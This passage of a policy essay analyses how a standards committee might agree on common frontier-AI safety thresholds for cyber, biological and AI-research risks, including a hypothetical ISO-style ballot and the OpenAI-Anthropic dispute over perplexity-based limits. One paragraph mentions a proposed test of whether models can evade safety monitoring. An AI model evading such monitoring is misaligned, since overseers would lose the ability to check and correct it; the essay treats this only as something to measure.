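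This floor corresponds to OpenAI's High level and to Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold, which describe roughly the same harm. Neither of the other two companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, so a committee would have to write any common upper level from scratch. That would mean asking two of the three companies to accept a new duty instead of aligning duties they already have. OpenAI had decided by September 2026 that its Astra model had reached Critical, but a rival with an equally capable model would have no matching threshold to apply.

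### Biological weapons and AI research

The same formula did not produce a floor for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can use past cases to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the likely damage. An attack also has several stages, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly but only a 1% chance of making and releasing the agent. The overall chance is 0.5%, and a model that gave perfect help with planning would raise it only to 1%. Help in the laboratory could matter far more, but most existing tests measure knowledge.

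Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as those without it, and people using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as well, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results lacked confidence intervals, so these differences could be noise.

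Yet the three companies' wording is quite similar here. All three describe a model that helps people with limited expertise or resources make biological weapons. A committee could probably agree on a sentence like that, but it would have no accepted test for whether a model fits the description.

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a floor that a model reaches if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They derived this from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate, which produces one extra year of progress after a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold rate for "several months". If that means three, it produces fifteen months of progress in three months, which is also one extra year. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible with almost any number.

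They chose OpenAI's version because it takes a more capable model to meet it, and called it the "minimum common denominator". This common threshold is weaker than Anthropic's own rule. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its own rule, but a speed-up of just under twofold, like the one METR calculated from Anthropic's August figures, would not meet the common threshold.

The choice of baseline matters almost as much as the multiple. Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method. Epoch AI, a research group, wrote the paper with Google DeepMind, which also paid for it. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, 2.66 times the pace of Anthropic's models during 2024. Mythos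 Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the floor.

However, Epoch AI found that progress across the industry sped up by 90% in April 2024. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, measuring Mythos Preview against the earlier, slower trend would raise the multiple from 2.66 to about 5.05, just above the floor. This calculation is rough because Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company and Anthropic's index uses different tests. But Anterola and colleagues suggest either 2024 or 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, so a committee could keep the agreed figure of five and still make the rule much stricter or weaker by choosing the years.

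### An illustrative ballot

Suppose a twelve-member committee voted on provisions like these. The committee and its members' preferences are imaginary. It has three developers, three business users, three evaluators and academics, and three public-interest groups. Under ISO's two tests, a proposal needs at least eight of the twelve votes in favour and no more than three against. The three developers would need one ally to block a proposal. If the rule were unanimity, any one of them could block it alone.

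The standard would be voluntary, and no common rule applies if a proposal fails, except that state and EU laws already require incident reports. The members vote as follows:

- **Incident reporting.** Everyone votes yes. Developers already have to report serious incidents, and a common form would save them work.
- **A shared test procedure.** One developer votes no because it thinks the test favours its rivals. One public-interest group votes no because it fears that a test with no consequences would make unsafe models look approved.
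- **A numerical capability threshold.** One developer already has a similar threshold and votes yes, while the other two vote no. A business user worried about losing access to the best models joins them, as does an evaluator who thinks the test is unreliable.
- **A duty to halt development.** All three developers vote no because rivals could stay outside a voluntary standard. Two business users vote no because they depend on new models. One evaluator votes no because nobody has defined when work could resume.

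| Provision | Developers in favour | Business users in favour | Evaluators and academics in favour | Public-interest groups in favour | Vote | Result | Under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12–0 | Pass | Pass |
| Shared test procedure | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10–2 | Pass | Fail |
| Numerical threshold | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8–4 | Fail | Fail |
| Duty to halt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6–6 | Fail | Fail |

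The numerical threshold is the only provision that fails the consensus ballot but would pass under a simple majority. The duty to halt would fail under both. In the consensus ballot, the threshold has the eight votes it needs but one too many against, so it would pass if one opponent switched sides. It would still fail if one opponent abstained, because three noes out of eleven votes is more than a quarter.

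Membership could matter more than the voting rule. If three more developers who oppose the threshold replaced the public-interest groups, the threshold would lose by 7 votes to 5 and fail under any of these rules. The standard's legal force matters too. If a law made the standard binding on every developer, the developers would no longer object to the duty to halt. If all three then voted yes, the duty would pass by 9 votes to 3. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its rivals might not pause too, so a binding rule might well win over some developers.

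The committee might never hold the 8–4 vote. The drafters could replace the test score with a phrase such as "substantial cyber capabilities", and all twelve members might accept it. The ballot would then look like a success, but each developer would decide for itself whether its model qualified.

A better way to win votes would be to make thresholds more like test procedures. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposed dividing each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model would need to have that ability. Developers would first agree on a list through the Frontier Model Forum, and bodies such as ISO or CEN-CENELEC would then turn it into a consensus standard. It is easier to agree on how to test for one narrow skill than on whether a model is dangerous overall. But the committee would still have to decide how many skills should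 trigger safeguards, and the same members would probably disagree about that.

### If failure no longer means no rule

The same twelve people can reach a different result if they expect something else to happen when a proposal fails. Suppose they expect a regulator to impose a stricter version. The developers and business users now prefer the committee's numerical threshold. So do all three evaluators, because a committee can correct a faulty test more easily than a regulator can. The public-interest groups vote no and wait for the regulator, but they have only three votes.

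One evaluator trusts a regulator more than a developer to decide when work may resume, so that evaluator votes with the public-interest groups against the proposal on the duty to halt. The proposal fails by one vote, and the regulator's stricter duty then takes effect.

Alternatively, suppose the standard already contains both provisions and their original opponents try to delete them.

| Provision | No rule if the proposal fails | Stricter rule from a regulator if it fails | Proposal to delete an existing provision |
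|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | 8–4, fails: no threshold | 9–3, passes: committee's threshold | 4–8, fails: threshold stays |
| Duty to halt | 6–6, fails: no duty | 8–4, fails: regulator's duty | 6–6, fails: duty stays |

A committee that would not adopt a duty to halt could not remove one either. This gives supporters of strict rules a reason to propose them early, while developers still think the thresholds are far away. However, the committee would also find it hard to fix an early rule that turned out to be badly designed.

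### The dispute over perplexity

Even developers that want a common limit disagree about what it should measure. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers could use perplexity as a shared measure. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its perplexity is low if it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

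overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

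Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports how four OpenAI models compare on loss and on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

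| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It could also have encouraged developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held at the limit could use the time to find better training methods. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws that assume pretraining will keep growing might miss the shift to other methods.

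The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan supports sharing loss data, so a committee could adopt limits on both loss and capability scores. It would then have to choose between "or" and "and". With limits of 0.89 and 140, a rule for models past either limit would have covered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, while a rule only for models past both would have covered none of the four. Reluctant members would have good reason to prefer "and", and few people outside the committee would notice the difference.

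### Sound objections and self-interested ones

An objection can be both self-interested and correct. For example, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their losses per token are then 0.77 and 0.56. A limit that applies below 0.7 would stop the second company but not the first, although their models are equally good.

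Anthropic would gain from raising that objection, but the objection would still be correct. The committee could solve the problem by measuring loss per character on the same text, provided that none of the models had seen the text in training. If a developer still opposed the limit after that fix, it would probably be objecting to having a limit at all.

Kaplan's main objection is harder to answer, and it is persuasive because the evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already called perplexity a useful measure that misses "at least half the picture". But he also complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests and did not name a specific alternative. A developer that criticises other people's limits without proposing its own can delay a standard indefinitely.

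Kaplan did propose an alternative four days later. According to Faisal, it combines a capability score, tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The proposal would limit Anthropic as well as its rivals, which makes the objection more credible. But Anthropic chooses the tests in its version of the capability index, so other developers could reasonably ask for someone else to calculate the score.

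OpenAI's motives are mixed too. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. But the difference in tokens would leave OpenAI further than Anthropic from any fixed limit on loss per token. ISO requires technical reasons for a negative vote, but these can't show which motive matters more, because a company that dislikes a limit can usually find a real flaw in it.

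### AI progress and the length of a ballot

A sound threshold could be out of date by the time a committee adopts it. Opus 4.6 never completed the simulated network attack in February 2026, but Mythos Preview completed it in most attempts in April. The two releases were 61 days apart, less than the twelve weeks that ISO allows for the vote to start a project. If Anthropic's models kept improving at the pace between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, their capability scores would rise by about 32 points during the 38 weeks of ISO's default ballots and consultations, compared with the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

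Laws have the same problem. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 models, including some of its most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California and New York law.

A committee could avoid some of the delay by standardising things that change more slowly, such as reporting deadlines and test procedures. A reporting deadline does not depend on how capable models are, and a test procedure can set out how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power it may use and how to replace a test that has become too easy. The committee could publish the numerical threshold separately as a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority under ISO's rules, so the imaginary committee's 8–4 vote would be enough.

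Waiting periods should also remain useful over time. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Developers could agree on such a rule without agreeing on how to measure intelligence, but they would still have to define a new frontier model. A company can check another's compliance only with access to its internal records, so outside auditors would be important here too.

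Slow procedures are less of an obstacle to a duty to halt, because the duty can refer to whatever threshold is current and the committee would not have to rewrite it for every new model. The main obstacle is that developers and their customers may not want such a duty.

### The case for a modest common floor

A weak common threshold may still reduce risk more than a strict policy at one company. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models online, and criminals use all five equally. The estimates by Anterola and colleagues imply that total harm falls by about 20% if one developer restricts its model to vetted customers, and by 42% if all five instead add safety filters, a much weaker safeguard. The common rule's advantage grows if criminals turned away by the strict company switch to another model.

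The same logic applies to accidents. If each of the five developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. Eliminating the risk at one developer lowers that chance to 7.8%, while halving the risk at all five lowers it to 4.9%.

The strictest company might relax its own policy to match a common floor. That would not change the conclusion in the filter example, because the 42% reduction already assumes that no company does more than the floor requires. A developer outside the agreement is a bigger problem. If it released an equally capable model for anyone to download, criminals could use that model without filters, and the other five companies' safeguards would achieve little. This is a strong reason to accept a weaker text if doing so brings in a reluctant developer, provided the text still requires that developer to do more than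 it already does.

The cyber floor would add a requirement at Anthropic, but all three companies could vote for the AI research floor without changing what they do. The AI research floor is no stricter than OpenAI's existing threshold, and it would take effect later than Anthropic's.
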